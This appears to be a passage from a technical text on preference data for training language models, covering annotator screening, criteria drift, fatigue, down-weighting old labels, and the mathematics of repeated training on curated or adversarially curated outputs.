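Developers can also remove people or their suspect judgements instead of pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Removing labels from people who weren't reading loses little useful information, but screening for inconsistency is harder to justify because it can remove a point of view along with the noise.

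When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the dataset of harm scores, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average scores also rose. The 13-point rise reported in the paper's abstract is actually the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half as much.

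Whether the new verdicts are better depends on why the inconsistent annotators scored lower. If they were inattentive, screening corrects a bias. If they really were more permissive, or if the gap comes from the scale itself, screening replaces a mixed group with a stricter one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such screening improves reward models.

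## Changes in annotators' criteria over time

Developers who keep labels from several rounds pool them across time as well as across people. Suppose every pair contains a longer and a shorter answer, and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time in the first round and 30% in the second. If the rounds are the same size and the developer trains on both together, the reward model learns that people choose the longer answer 45% of the time, which doesn't match their choices in either round.

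Old labels can also outweigh new ones. If annotators prefer the longer answer 60% of the time in three rounds and 30% in the latest, the pooled rate is 52.5%, so the reward model still scores longer answers higher although annotators now mostly reject them. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and an initial policy that writes long and short answers equally often, the optimal policy writes the long one 73% of the time. If the developer used only the newest labels, the optimal policy would almost never write the long one.

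One explanation for the fall is criteria drift, a change in the criteria an annotator applies. Unlike random inconsistency, drift has a direction. But the fall can also occur when nobody's criteria have changed, so the old labels may not be out of date.

### Four causes of the same fall

| What changed | How the share falls from 60% to 30% | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator's criteria | She comes to see long answers as padding | Shown her old pairs again after a rest, she reverses many choices, mostly towards the short answer |
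| Attention within a session | She judges half the pairs as before and picks the short answer in the rest because it is quicker to read | The shift grows during a session and disappears after a break |
| Staff or instructions | Half the team picks long answers 90% of the time and half 30%, and the first half leaves | The rate changes on a known date; after a change of staff, those who stay label as before |
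| The outputs | Correct answers used to be longer, but now nearly every answer is correct | Old pairs still get their old labels |

A change in the policy's outputs is the cause most easily mistaken for drift in the annotator's criteria. Our annotator gives 2 points for correctness, 1 for clarity and 0.5 for brevity. Suppose that in half the first-round pairs only the longer answer is correct, and she picks it 82% of the time. In the other half the answers differ only in length, and she picks the longer one 38% of the time. Overall, she picks the longer answer 60% of the time. By the second round all the policy's answers are correct, but in 40% of pairs the longer answer is also less clear, and she picks it only 18% of the time. The remaining pairs still differ only in length, and she picks the longer answer 38% of the time. Her overall rate of picking the longer answer falls to 30%, although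 she scores answers the same way in both rounds.

The annotator's weights are the same in both rounds, so all her labels are still good evidence about them. Pooling the two rounds does no harm here if the reward model can distinguish correctness and clarity from length. Discarding the first round would remove the only labels that show how much she cares about correctness.

To separate these causes, a developer needs to record who made each label, when, and under which instructions, and have annotators judge some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets lack repeated items and timing information. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell which of the four causes produced a change in public data.

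### How grading changes the grader

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of people writing automatic tests for a language model. The researchers gave nine industry practitioners a prompt for extracting named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built, which suggested criteria for them to edit and then generated several automatic checks for each one. Meanwhile, the participants marked outputs good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their marks. Sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes.

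Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another started to wonder whether "Nike" should count as an entity when the tweet said "#Nike", because some outputs kept the hash sign and others dropped it.

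Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. A short rule doesn't settle cases its author didn't foresee, and a model's outputs include many such cases. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead marked an output bad twice despite finding it acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Labels can therefore look consistent even after an annotator's criteria have changed.

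The researchers doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see next. They compare this to courts, where judges have to keep working out what a rule means as new cases arise. Their study couldn't test this, since the sessions were short and nobody returned on another day to grade the same outputs. The participants were also developers, who could decide for themselves what a good output was. Annotators working from a company's guidelines have less freedom to change the standard, though they still have to interpret it.

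Later studies found similar revisions. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) followed 15 people at one company as they wrote criteria for an automatic judge. Some made their criteria more specific and others made theirs broader, so a team's labels need not shift in one direction even if every member's criteria drift.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria that experts and lay users set before and after seeing a model's outputs. Afterward, people were more likely to add criteria about formatting and readability, while some of their earlier themes became less common. The paper suggests that seeing the outputs may have narrowed their attention. Seeing outputs also affected the criteria that language models set for the same tasks, so the paper raises the question of how much of the apparent drift is a real change in criteria and how much is a response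 to the particular outputs.

### Whether the newer labels are better

One could argue that refined criteria are better, so the older labels are faulty. Suppose an annotator discovers in the second round that confident answers often cite sources that don't exist. She starts checking sources, her choices change, and she would now reject her old labels. Training on those labels would teach the policy that invented sources are acceptable, so the developer should correct or drop them. Teachers do something similar when they revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays and regrade the first ones.

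This reply is convincing when people add a criterion after noticing a real fault, but less so for the two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns. They may have realised that the strict rule was unreasonable, or got used to what the model could do. If they only got used to it, the older grades are better evidence of what they originally wanted.

Experience doesn't reliably improve judgement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged language models' answers over three rounds, with a more analytical approach in the last. Throughout, they tended to favour dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. A developer who kept only the judgements from the last round would have kept this bias.

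One way to find out whether a change in an annotator's criteria is an improvement is to show her a pair of answers with both of her choices and ask which she now stands by, and why. Having her judge answers from a different model would also help, because she should still check sources if she has learned to do so, but her standard may change again if she has only got used to the first model's habits.

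### Fatigue

Fatigue is easiest to measure when questions have right answers. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, people sorted small photographs into ten categories such as cat and truck. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) identifies nine annotators who passed the dataset's attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

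The researchers chose these nine because they declined, so the number doesn't show how common the problem is. Some declines also happen by chance. If someone labels 100 images in each half of a session and is right 90% of the time, her accuracy will fall by more than ten points in a little under 1% of sessions, even if her attention never changes. A mammography study of 197 radiologists, which Mou and colleagues cite, gives stronger evidence of changes over a working day. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

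Preference labels usually can't be checked against correct answers, so researchers look for signs of inattention in the labels themselves. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how many times in a row each of three people gave the same label as they labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two of the three annotators, and their long runs became more frequent from the fifth batch on, when agreement was falling fastest.

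Longer runs of the same label would be weak evidence of fatigue on their own. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label makes up 65% and the other two split the rest equally, the average is about 1.9. Runs would therefore lengthen if later texts were more alike, even if the annotator stayed attentive. The fall in agreement makes fatigue more plausible, but a better test would compare each annotator's runs with the runs that appear when the same labels are shuffled.

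Fatigue does the most damage to training when it shifts labels in a consistent direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in annotators' state while they work systematically distort their labels. If a whole team gets tired in the afternoon and starts picking the shorter answer, the errors won't cancel out. The paper proposes auditing for such effects, which is sensible, but it doesn't establish how large they are in real preference data.

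*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists fatigue and the order of questions among the influences on people's choices, and notes that preference learning typically assumes stable preferences. A developer can reduce the effect of order by shuffling the pairs separately for each annotator, so that the same ones don't always come last.

### What instructions and interfaces can change

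A developer can change people's choices without changing what they value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed this with a driving game. A vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and 50 for reaching a goal. Participants said which of two short stretches of driving they preferred.

People can reasonably compare two stretches of driving in at least two ways. Suppose that in one stretch, a detour, the vehicle moves three squares away from the goal and collects a coin, for a total of −2. In the other, it moves three squares directly towards the goal without collecting a coin, for a total of −3. Someone who adds up the points (the partial return) prefers the detour. Someone who considers how far each stretch falls short of the best possible driving (the regret) prefers the direct route, which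 has a regret of 0. The detour has a regret of 5, because it leaves the vehicle six squares further from the goal than the direct route and gains only one extra point. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a person who judges by partial return picks the detour 73% of the time, and one who judges by regret picks it less than 1% of the time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to steer people towards one of these methods. When they displayed each stretch's partial return or regret, people's choices came close to the intended method. Training people to use a method had a similar effect. But when participants in a follow-up experiment had to apply the training to a new task, their choices did not follow one of the methods, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. Rewording the question had the weakest effect, which was significant only for some methods in some settings.

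The rules of the game stayed the same, so these interventions changed how people turned a fixed set of values into choices. If a developer rewords the question between two rounds, the labels may therefore change even if annotators' values don't. The researchers expect their methods to matter most when people judge long sequences of actions. For single answers from a language model, the differences between these methods mostly disappear. However, they cite Treiman and colleagues, who found that people who believe their labels will train a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm they consider desirable. Telling annotators what the labels are for might therefore shift their choices.

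Instructions also change for reasons that have little to do with annotators. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked in teams that evaluate language models. One dominant person usually decided the criteria, though that person's role varied between teams. One participant recalled colleagues who had implemented only the requirements they thought the model could meet. When such a team revises its guidelines, the new labels follow a different standard even if no annotator has changed their mind.

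Nie and colleagues, who trained Meta's chat characters over 15 versions, deliberately made only minimal changes to their annotation guidelines as the product developed. They credit this for the compatibility of labels from different periods. Even so, one of their reward models matched only 61.9% and 54.6% of the choices in two datasets it hadn't been trained on, and the researchers concluded that each batch of data had fairly distinct preference patterns. They blame the weakest results on the changing nature of live conversations, which would mean that the outputs changed rather than the criteria. That is plausible, but without old pairs that annotators judged again later, they can't rule out a change in the criteria.

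### Exposure to model outputs

Annotators read thousands of model outputs, and much of the public now uses chatbots. This could change what people want from an answer. The available studies show that using AI can change some preferences, but they don't measure choices between two answers.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned people to a month of daily conversations with an AI system about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Among those who discussed personal matters, the share who would prefer to share such matters with a human in future fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Their odds of preferring AI at the end were about three times those of the non-personal group, after adjusting for their initial preference (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.4). For example, if 10% of the non-personal group preferred AI, an odds ratio of three would mean that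 about 25% of the personal group did. All the groups used AI daily, so the difference came from the topic of the conversations rather than from exposure alone.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, had 992 participants ask language models, some of which were personalised, for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how participants interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation. An annotator's reactions might therefore change over her first week even if the answers don't adapt to her.

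Evidence over a longer period suggests more stability. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had described in November 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By September 2025, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. When the researchers showed participants their original statements, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

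But people can easily agree with their own words, especially when those words are general. Our annotator could write "I want correct, clear and brief answers" in both years even if she had doubled the weight she gives to brevity. The PRISM-X result is good evidence that people rarely abandon their stated aims, but it can't rule out changes in how they weigh those aims against one another.

### Testing for drift with hidden repeats

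The most direct test for drift is to have annotators relabel old items without telling them the items are repeats. Random inconsistency should change labels about equally often in both directions, whereas drift should change them mostly in one direction.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used this test in a study of writing style, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of them, called A1 and A2 in the paper, read 1,000 sentences from research papers that contained the phrase "rather than". They marked each use as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing which paper it came from. They labelled the sentences in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers.

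A1 gave the same label on 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) and A2 on 67 (84%). The researchers then checked the direction of the changes. A1 changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. A2 changed two to "annoying" and none the other way. McNemar's test uses only the labels that changed, and tests whether they moved in one direction more often than expected by chance. A1's changes almost balance. A2's two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance, so they are no evidence of drift.

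Neither result rules out drift. The test would easily detect a change as large as the one from 60% to 30%, because a net total of about 24 of the 80 labels would move towards the short answer. A fall of five percentage points would be a net move of only four labels. If 12 labels moved one way and eight the other, for instance, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time.

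Items were also repeated only within a batch, so the repeats couldn't reveal a change between batches. A2 found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no clear trend within either batch. The paper's test for a rise over the whole period gives a p-value of 0.07, so the increase could be due to chance. To test for a change between days, the researchers would have needed to repeat first-batch items in the second batch.

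A1 reported becoming more annoyed by the phrase over time and noticing patterns that had not stood out before. Yet A1 found 11.5% of 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. The kind of use that annoyed A1 may have changed, though. In the first batch, 17% of the annoying uses and 12% of the legitimate ones had "we" as the subject of the main clause. In the second, 41% and 13% did. The researchers tested about 640 grammatical patterns, so a few differences like this could be due to chance. Still, the example shows how an annotator's criteria could change while the share of each label stays the same.

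In a later set of sentences, A1's rate for 2026 papers rose to 17.9% while A2's fell to 5.0%. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the average of the two rates rose only from about 10% to 11%. A developer should therefore test each annotator separately for drift, and look at the features behind the labels as well as the label totals.

### Discarding, down-weighting and relabelling old data

Discarding the old labels removes any conflict with the new ones but leaves less data, so old labels are worth keeping if the change is small and new labels are scarce. Suppose each round has 100 labels and the developer wants to estimate the current rate. If the rate fell from 60% to 30%, using only the second round gives a typical error of about 4.6 percentage points, while pooling both rounds gives about 15 because the old labels bias the estimate upwards. If the rate fell only from 60% to 55%, pooling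 gives a slightly smaller typical error, 4.3 points compared with 5.0. With 10,000 labels per round, discarding the old labels is more accurate even for this small fall, with a typical error of 0.5 points compared with 2.5 for pooling.

As a compromise, *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which allows the reward in the Bradley-Terry model to change over time. Its loss gives older pairs less weight, at a rate set by a parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In our two-round example, the estimate is 40% if labels lose half their weight each round and 33% if they lose nine-tenths. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO and the estimate returns to 45%.

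NS-DPO allows preferences to change suddenly as well as gradually, but its theoretical guarantee depends on an upper limit on their total change, which a developer rarely knows in advance. Discounting by age also treats all criteria alike. If our annotator has changed only her view of brevity, her old labels on correctness are still as reliable as new ones, but they lose as much weight as her equally old labels on brevity.

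*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, explains that a model can often keep old facts while it learns new ones, but when old and new preferences contradict each other, somebody has to decide which should prevail. The usual remedies for forgetting are therefore not enough. The survey describes two methods, CPPO and COPR, that weigh new preferences against old ones, and another, LifeAlign, that points towards retrieving past preferences when they are relevant. In our example, a developer could give the reward model the round as an input. The model could then learn 60% for the first round and 30% for the second, while still learning about correctness from both.

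*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) aims to adapt a reward model to new preferences using examples supplied with the task. It proves that response times can provide information that is needed to identify the new reward and missing from choices alone. This could help a developer respond to drift with fewer new labels. But fatigue can also change how long people take to answer, so it might be misread as a change in preferences.

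Relabelling costs more per pair, but it can show whether the old labels are wrong. A developer could start by asking the original annotators to judge a random sample of old pairs again. If they make the same choices, the outputs have probably changed rather than the annotators' criteria, and the old data can stay. If they reverse their choices only on pairs where length is the deciding factor, the developer can relabel those pairs and keep the rest. This works best while the original annotators are still available, because a different choice by new staff could mean that criteria have drifted or just that two people disagree.

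## Repeated training on selected outputs

Developers can also train for many rounds without asking annotators for more feedback, using only outputs that a reward model or a product's users have chosen. This data excludes the rejected outputs, so the new model can't learn from how they differ from the chosen ones.

Discarding the rejected outputs loses evidence about what people prefer. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and people shown one of each prefer the first style 55% of the time. A developer who records both outputs in 10,000 random pairs can estimate that 55% with a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. If the developer keeps only the winners, and knows that the styles were equally common at first, the typical error is 1.0 points, about the same as recording both outputs in only 5,000 pairs.

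### The best of n outputs

The simplest rule is to draw $n$ outputs and keep the one with the highest score, as the *Llama 2* team did in rejection sampling. To see how far this moves the policy, give each output a rank $u$, the share of the policy's outputs that it would beat. An output of rank $u$ wins if the other $n-1$ all rank below it, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the output's probability by $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

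$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 8$ this is 1.20 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, or 1.74 bits.

Naming one of eight samples takes 3 bits, but selecting the best one typically moves the policy by less than that. Selection makes an output 8 times as likely, which corresponds to 3 bits, only if the output beats everything else the policy could write. On average, the best of eight beats about 89% of the policy's outputs, and selection makes an output of that rank about 3.5 times as likely, which corresponds to 1.8 bits. The winner's position among the eight doesn't affect the policy, because the samples are interchangeable and training ignores their order.

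The formula gives an upper limit, because ties reduce how far the policy moves. If the policy can write only two answers, each half the time, the best of eight samples is the better answer 99.6% of the time, and the policy moves by 0.96 bits, below the limit of 1.74. Drawing more samples has diminishing effects, and going from 8 to 64 raises the limit only to 4.58 bits.

The divergence also doesn't measure how much the policy has learned about anyone's criteria. A reward model that ranked answers by some irrelevant feature, with no ties, would move the policy by the same 1.74 bits.

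### Selection over many rounds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) modelled repeated training on selected outputs in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. One of their examples is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images for each prompt. Users ask for a larger version of the one they like, and a public dataset contains only these enlarged images. Researchers call this kind of selection "curation".

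In each round, the policy $p_t$ produces $K$ independent outputs. The chooser scores each output $x$ at $r(x)$, which gives it a weight of $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$. Under an extended Bradley-Terry rule, an output's chance of winning is its weight divided by the total weight of all $K$ outputs. The next policy reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, which assumes unlimited data and a perfect learner. Since any of the $K$ positions could hold the winner,

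$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\cdot K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + W}\right]$$

where $W$ is the total weight of the $K-1$ rivals, and the average is over the rivals that the policy might produce. The factor that multiplies $p_t(x)$ is always below $K$, so a small $K$ limits how much one round can change the policy.

When $K$ is very large, $W$ is close to $K$ times the policy's average weight. Each round then multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. After $t$ rounds, the policy is proportional to

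$$p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

The optimal policy under the standard KL-penalised objective has the same form, with $1/\beta$ in place of $t$. Ferbach and colleagues therefore conclude that $t$ rounds of curation are equivalent to RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. Twenty rounds correspond to $\beta = 0.05$. The value of 0.01 that Meta used for some Llama 2 models would correspond to 100 rounds, if training reached the optimum.

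With a fixed reward model, anyone who had the first policy could calculate the twentieth without running the rounds in between. If users make the choices, each round produces new evidence about them, but the policy follows the same path as long as their criteria stay the same.

### A 55:45 preference after twenty rounds

Suppose again that two styles are equally common at first and one is preferred 55:45. With $K = 2$, half the pairs in the first round contain the same style twice, so the choice can't affect the proportions. In the other half, the favoured style wins 55% of the time, so its overall share rises only from 50% to 52.5%. In general, a share of $p$ becomes $p + 0.1\,p(1-p)$ after one round. With very large $K$, each round instead multiplies the odds of the favoured style by 55/45.

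| Rounds | Favoured style, $K = 2$ | Favoured style, very large $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 55% |
| 5 | 62% | 73% |
| 10 | 73% | 88% |
| 20 | 89% | 98% |

The final policy still favours the style people preferred, but its proportions no longer show how strong the preference was. With large $K$, a preference of 73:27 would reach 98% in four rounds. A developer who sees a model write one style 98% of the time can't tell whether this came from a mild preference over many rounds or a strong one over a few.

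If the developer knows the number of rounds and the original shares, they can at first recover the strength of the preference. After 20 rounds, the odds are about 55 to 1. The logarithm of 55 is 4.0, and dividing it by 20 gives 0.2, the logarithm of 55/45. But after 40 rounds, the other style appears about once in 3,000 outputs, so there is a 72% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none. From such a sample, the developer could still identify the favoured style but could only put a lower limit on how much people preferred it.

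### Why reward rises and variety falls

With large $K$, selection makes each output more common in proportion to its weight, so the new average weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[w] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t[w^2]}{\mathbb{E}_t[w]} = \mathbb{E}_t[w] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[w]}{\mathbb{E}_t[w]}.$$

Only ratios between weights matter, so the two styles can have weights of 55 and 45. At first the average is 50 and the variance is 25, so one round raises the average by 25/50, to 50.5. By the time the favoured style has a share of 98%, the variance is about 1.7 and another round adds only 0.03. Selection raises the average only while the weights vary, and it reduces that variation. The same relation holds in natural selection, with reproductive success in place of $w$.

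For any $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average rises by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest score the initial policy can reach. The average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$. If the variance stayed above some fixed amount, the average would eventually have to pass that limit, so the variance must shrink to zero.

Some variety survives. If the initial policy gives the top-scoring outputs some probability, the process converges to the initial policy restricted to those outputs, with their relative frequencies unchanged. A model trained this way on our annotator's choices would still vary in anything she doesn't care about, such as whether an explanation of leap years mentions Julius Caesar. But her trade-offs would be lost, because an answer she scores 0.1 points below the best still disappears, only more slowly than one she scores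 3 points below. The process also can't produce an output that the initial policy never produces.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image generator on 50,000 of the photographs. In each round they generated 50,000 new images, used a simulated chooser to select 2,500, and retrained the generator on those. When the chooser preferred images that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, the generator was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds.

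In another test, the chooser preferred images that the classifier was confident about, regardless of class. The distribution of images across the ten classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Selecting for detail could lengthen answers in the same way, if more detailed answers tend to be longer.

### Mixing in original data

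A developer can slow or stop the collapse by adding some original data to every round. Suppose half of each training set comes from the initial policy, which produces both styles equally often, and the other half consists of winners. With large $K$, the favoured style's share then settles at 55% instead of approaching 100%. If only a tenth of the data is original, the share settles at 79%, and the rarer style can never fall below 5% because the original data alone supply that much.

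The mixture also preserves some evidence of how strong the preference was. When half the data is original, a 55:45 preference leads to a share of 55% and a 73:27 preference leads to a share of 67%, no matter how many rounds follow. A developer who knows the proportion of original data can calculate the preference from the share.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that under such mixing the average of $e^r$ stays above its initial value, provided that scores vary at the start. They also bound how far the policy can move. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of chosen to original data, the KL divergence from the initial policy is at most

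$$-\log\left(1-\lambda(K-1)\right).$$

This bound applies only if chosen outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. For users choosing among $K = 4$ images, that means less than a quarter. Above that share, the policy may still be stable, but the theorem does not guarantee it. In a CIFAR-10 test with one third chosen images and two thirds real images, the classes stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

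Original data keep the policy varied, but they contain no evidence about what the choosers want. They can also limit the policy's improvement. If the initial model is often wrong and the choosers prefer correct answers, the original data reintroduce its errors in every round.

### Choosers with different standards

The results so far assume one fixed standard for selecting outputs. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when choosers disagree. In its model, each selection uses one of two reward functions, drawn at random, with probability $q$ of drawing the first. The next policy trains on all the selected outputs together.

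Suppose 60% of users always pick a short answer when they see one, and 40% always pick a long one. If everyone sees a very large number of answers, each user finds one of the length they prefer, so 60% of the winners are short. A model trained on the winners in each round therefore keeps writing short answers 60% of the time. A single reward model trained on the pooled choices would have pushed that share towards 100%.

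The general theorem has two main conditions. Outputs that neither group favours must become rarer in every round, and each group must score the other's favourites well below its own. If the groups' tastes are distinct enough, given the groups' sizes, neither group's favourites disappear. As the tastes become more distinct, the long-run shares of the two groups' favourites approach $q$ and $1-q$.

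How reliably people choose affects the result a good deal. For two possible answers and very large $K$, the long-run share of short answers is

$$\frac{q-(1-s)}{2s-1}$$

where $s$ is how often members of each group would pick their favourite from a pair. With 60% of users favouring short answers, the share is 61% if $s$ is 95%, and 72% if $s$ is 73%. If $s$ is 60% or less, long answers disappear altogether.

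The number of answers that each person sees matters as well. The main theorems assume very large $K$. With smaller $K$, and users who always pick their favourite length when they see it, the same 60:40 division gives these results:

| Answers shown to each user | Long-run share of short answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 8 | 61% |
| Very many | 60% |

When users choose between two answers, short ones win 60% of the mixed pairs, as they would if every user mildly preferred them. As long answers become rarer, the 40% of users who like them increasingly see two short answers and can't express their preference. Choices between two outputs, the usual form of a preference label, therefore don't prevent collapse here. Falahati and colleagues bound the error from using a finite $K$, but note that part of the argument then needs an extra condition.

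One experiment on CIFAR-10 used choosers who each preferred a different class. It measured variety by the entropy of the classes, which is 2.30 nats when all ten are equally common. The final entropy was 0.03 nats with one preference, 1.10 with two equally common preferences, and 1.69 with five.

Unequal groups did much worse than the limiting theory suggests. When the first preference governed 30% of selections, the entropy was only 0.04. A 30:70 split between two classes would give 0.61, so the model had almost entirely lost the smaller group's class. At 40% the entropy was 0.79. The theory guarantees survival only under its conditions, so incomplete separation between the rewards or too few images per choice could explain the loss. The image-quality score also improved as preferences were added, but it compares the model's images with the original ten classes, so greater variety improves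 it even if individual images look no better.

Another test used GPT-2, an early language model, with two equally common preferences for different answer lengths. The model's answers stayed more varied when the two preferred lengths were further apart.

Falahati and colleagues also interpret the final mixture as a fair compromise. When the two groups' tastes are fully separate, the mixture solves a weighted Nash bargaining problem, meaning that it maximises the product of the two groups' gains, each raised to the power of that group's influence. Each group's gain is measured against the outcome where the other group gets everything. But the first group always gets a share of $q$, however much either group cares. If 60% of users slightly prefer short answers and the other 40% can hardly use them, the result is still 60:40. The fairness of the compromise therefore depends on whether $q$ is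 fair, and a developer may be the one who sets it.

### Choosers who want the model to fail

The same mathematics describes sabotage. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a platform whose competitor employs people to make misleading choices. Suppose that a share $\phi$ of choosers are malicious and give outputs weights of $\tilde w$, while the rest use their true weights $w$. With large $K$, the average true weight changes in each round by

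$$(1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[w,\tilde w]}{\mathbb{E}[\tilde w]}.$$

The first term is the improvement from honest choices. The second depends on the covariance, which is positive if malicious choosers tend to favour outputs that honest ones also like. In that case the model still improves. If some people choose at random, the covariance is zero, and they slow the improvement without reversing it.

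A negative covariance can make the better style lose share, especially when honest preferences are mild. Suppose that 80% of choosers are honest and pick the better of two equally common styles 55% of the time, while the other 20% pick the worse one 90% of the time. Because the minority chooses more decisively, the better style wins only $0.8 \times 55\% + 0.2 \times 10\%$, or 46%, of the first round, and its share keeps falling in later rounds.

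In a CIFAR-10 simulation, Wei and Zhang assigned the ten classes rewards from 10 points for the most preferred to 1 for the least. After one round of honest choices, the average reward was 6.36. When an attacker targeted 20% of the comparisons in that round, the average was between 5.47 and 5.65, depending on the attack. An even mixture of classes scores 5.5, so the attacks cancelled most or all of the improvement. Over more rounds of one such attack, the reward fell steadily. When the same share of comparisons was reversed at random, the reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated.

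Adding original photographs pulled the model back towards the original mixture of classes but not towards what users preferred. Removing unusual choices might help, but Wei and Zhang warn that this could also remove the sincere preferences of minorities. Their equation for the policy has the same form as the one for two groups of honest users, except that malicious choosers are the second group. A developer therefore can't tell from the winning outputs alone whether an unusual choice came from a malicious chooser or from an honest user with unusual taste.

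### An owner and a public

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models two choosers who act one after the other. A company that owns a model first selects the outputs for training. The public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to keep and share, and these enter the data for later rounds. The company and the public each apply the same standard in every round, and the original data eventually become a negligible part of the total.

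The paper describes three regimes. If the owner and the public have the same favourite outputs, the model collapses onto them. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preferences determine only which of those become common. The paper attributes the owner's advantage in the last case to moving first.

However, the simplified update that the paper analyses sets the next policy equal to the owner's selection from the current one, so the public never influences the policy. The result for a single chooser then implies that all of the owner's favourites survive, including any that the public dislikes.

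If each round applied both choices in turn, with large $K$, an output's probability would instead grow with the sum of the two scores. The overlap would still win if there was one. Without an overlap, the result would depend on the size of each side's score differences. If the owner scored short answers 1 point above detailed ones, and the public scored detailed answers 3 points above short ones, detailed answers would take over even though the owner chose first.

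The paper also states an impossibility theorem. When the owner and the public have different favourites, repeated Bradley-Terry curation can't achieve all of the following:

- outputs that only one side likes best survive, for both sides
- swapping the two sides' preferences doesn't change the result
- the result doesn't depend on the initial policy.

This claim is too strong for Bradley-Terry curation in general. Suppose there are two possible answers, each side has a different and clear favourite, and a coin toss decides whose standard is used for each selection. With large $K$, the model ends up writing each answer half the time, whatever mixture it started from, and swapping the sides does not change this result, so all three conditions hold. The theorem can therefore apply at most to particular procedures, such as the one in which the owner always goes first. The third condition is the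 hardest to meet when several outputs tie as someone's favourite, because their relative frequencies usually depend on the initial policy.

The experiments provide only limited evidence that the owner gains an advantage from going first. In one, the outputs were points on a plane, and the owner and the public each preferred points inside their own circle. When the circles didn't overlap, the points gathered in the owner's circle. But the owner kept 100 points from a dataset of at least 1,000, while the public kept 50 of 200 new ones. The owner's selection was much stricter, which could explain the result even if going first gave no advantage.

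In the other experiment, GPT-2 wrote short texts and the two sides preferred different numbers of words. When their preferred ranges did not overlap, the average length settled at around four words. The paper's text gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words, but a figure caption gives three to four. The owner prevailed if the caption is correct, but the result satisfied neither side if the text is correct.

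### Models that train on each other's outputs

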